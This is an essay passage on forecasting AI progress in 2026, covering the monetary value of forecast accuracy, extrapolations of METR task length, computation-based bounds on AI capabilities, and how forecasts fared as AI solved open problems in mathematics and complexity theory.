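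The choice of questions also matters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted that most of the questions resolved by then covered short-term topics with plenty of data. It also put the superforecasters almost 50% ahead of the nearest AI on market questions, a lead that has since disappeared. A forecaster can't assume that AI will also catch up on long-term questions that call for more judgment.

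A simple model turns accuracy into money. Suppose an event would cost a company $1 million, and the company can protect itself by paying a fraction c of that. It should pay if the forecast probability p is above c. With hindsight, protection that turns out to be unnecessary wastes c million dollars, and going without it when the event happens wastes 1 − c million. If c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average waste in millions is

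(1 − p)²/2 if the event happens, and p²/2 if it doesn't,

which is half the Brier score. An improvement of 0.01 in the Brier score, about what expertise was worth in the earlier example of an evenly matched game, therefore saves $5,000 per decision on average. That is trivial for one decision and $5 million for a thousand of them.

People complete month-long software projects, so a forecast of whether AI will do the same depends almost entirely on the pace of progress. Todd reports that in April 2026 the best model reached an 80% success rate on METR's software tasks that take a person three hours, and that his forecast of six hours by the end of the year seems on track.

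A month is about 167 working hours, which is 4.8 doublings from six hours. At the rate METR reported in 2025, one doubling every seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks in autumn 2029. If task length doubles every four months instead, it would reach them in mid-2028. Someone who needs only a 50% chance of success can expect this sooner. If errors are equally likely at every step, the tasks AI can complete at that rate are about three times as long, which moves the dates up to autumn 2028 and early 2028.

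These dates are for projects like METR's tasks. Agents can manage much longer projects when automatic tests catch their errors, for example when they translate an existing program into another language and can compare the two versions. They may not manage messier projects until later. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) expected existing benchmarks to be largely saturated by 2028, but expected rare errors to keep AI out of settings that demand very high reliability until at least 2029.

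### Deriving limits from computing power

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) propose deriving bounds on a system's capabilities from its computational resources. Such a bound would be valuable because it would hold even for a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

Matrix multiplication shows what such a bound might look like. OpenAI's November theorem, as Computational Complexity gives it, states that a circuit of arithmetic operations needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n grids of numbers. Suppose a machine can do 10¹⁸ of these operations a second. Then

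n^2.25/2 ≤ 10¹⁸, so n ≤ (2 × 10¹⁸)^(1/2.25) ≈ 136 million.

No program that works this way, including one written by a superintelligence, can multiply larger grids exactly on that machine in one second. With a thousand times as much computing power, the limit rises to about 2.9 billion.

Even this bound has been proved only for circuits that add, subtract, multiply and divide whole numbers or fractions as single units, not for circuits that work on individual bits. The blogger Bill Gasarch thinks it probably holds for those too.

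It is much easier to calculate what a particular method can't do. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would have about a one in ten trillion chance of finding a 128-bit key within a year. But this limit applies only to attackers who try keys one by one.

For now, the proposal works best for narrow mathematical tasks, which are rarely the ones people worry about. Nobody has a useful lower bound on the computation needed for persuasion, research or software design. The value of the bounded-optimal program would be the right quantity to use, but nobody can calculate it for a large AI system.

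### How forecasts have turned out

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 94% in September 2026, more than three years earlier than he expected. He also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

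Belief in limits explains only a little of why Todd's early forecasts were too low. He says the main reason was that he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. But in mathematics he also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, which is close to assuming a ceiling. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. The median respondent in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected this kind of achievement to take until about 2054, but it happened in September 2026.

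Some of the errors were smaller. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right, although the same survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. But forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low before. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that this happened in a 2022 tournament, where superforecasters again underestimated AI the most.

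Fortnow's forecast about P versus NP is a cleaner test of forecasting from a problem's difficulty. In June, *Respect the P v NP Problem* predicted that nobody would prove even some much easier statements, such as that no algorithm solves every SAT problem in a number of steps proportional to the square of the problem's size. It also described a "huge chasm" between the unit distance problem, which AI had just solved, and the Millennium problems. Fortnow couldn't get an AI to write a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact in complexity theory.

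The remarks about AI's abilities were out of date within about three months. By late November, AI had produced Lean proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of Valiant's conjecture about the permanent. Fortnow wrote that month that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next.

P versus NP is still open. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that before OpenAI released its model in October, it tried the model on about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and related fields. The model solved roughly 10% of them and used an average of about three hours of computation on each one it solved. Neither P versus NP nor the question of whether every problem with a fast randomised method also has a fast method without randomness was among the solved problems.

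That is only weak evidence that these problems are beyond AI. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question about quantum computing from 2009, was also missing from the October release, and a startup proved it within weeks using an internal Claude model. Fortnow hasn't changed his forecast for P versus NP, but Root.cz (2026) reports that Aaronson feels for the first time that a proof that P ≠ NP may not be far off. Six months without a proof is little evidence for a forecast about Fortnow's lifetime. His best remaining argument is that nobody has a workable approach.

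Forecasts that rely on unproved limits have a mixed record. In a November post on the Computational Complexity blog, Gasarch counted four hardness assumptions that AI had settled in about a month. The Unique Games Conjecture turned out to be true, and the other three were false. One of these was the exponential time hypothesis. Another was a conjecture about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and many researchers believed that no method could improve on this by any fixed power of n, but Anthropic's model found one that takes about n^1.9992. The last assumption, about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, failed by a similarly small margin, with n^2.9995 steps instead of n³.

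These assumptions predicted practical computing much better than Gasarch's count suggests. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n². The new method would halve the number of steps only once the list had about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Impagliazzo told AFP that the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis would immediately affect almost no one outside the field (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

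Two years earlier, Gasarch had drafted an explanation of why he trusted these assumptions, and it gives a reason to trust P ≠ NP more than the assumptions that failed. A fast method for SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP, so failed attempts to find a fast method for any of those problems support P ≠ NP. Only about 15 to 20 problems were known to be tied to the conjecture about three numbers in this way, so it had the support of far fewer failed attempts.

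The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture predicted a limit on quantum computers and was later proved. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about a huge collection of random bits with vastly fewer look-ups than an ordinary computer, at least for most collections. Aaronson had expected this since 2009. After the proof, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead", a claim he later partly corrected. The theorem rules out one kind of quantum advantage that most experts already doubted. It doesn't affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Peter Shor's method for factoring numbers, because that method relies on a repeating pattern that random bits don't have.
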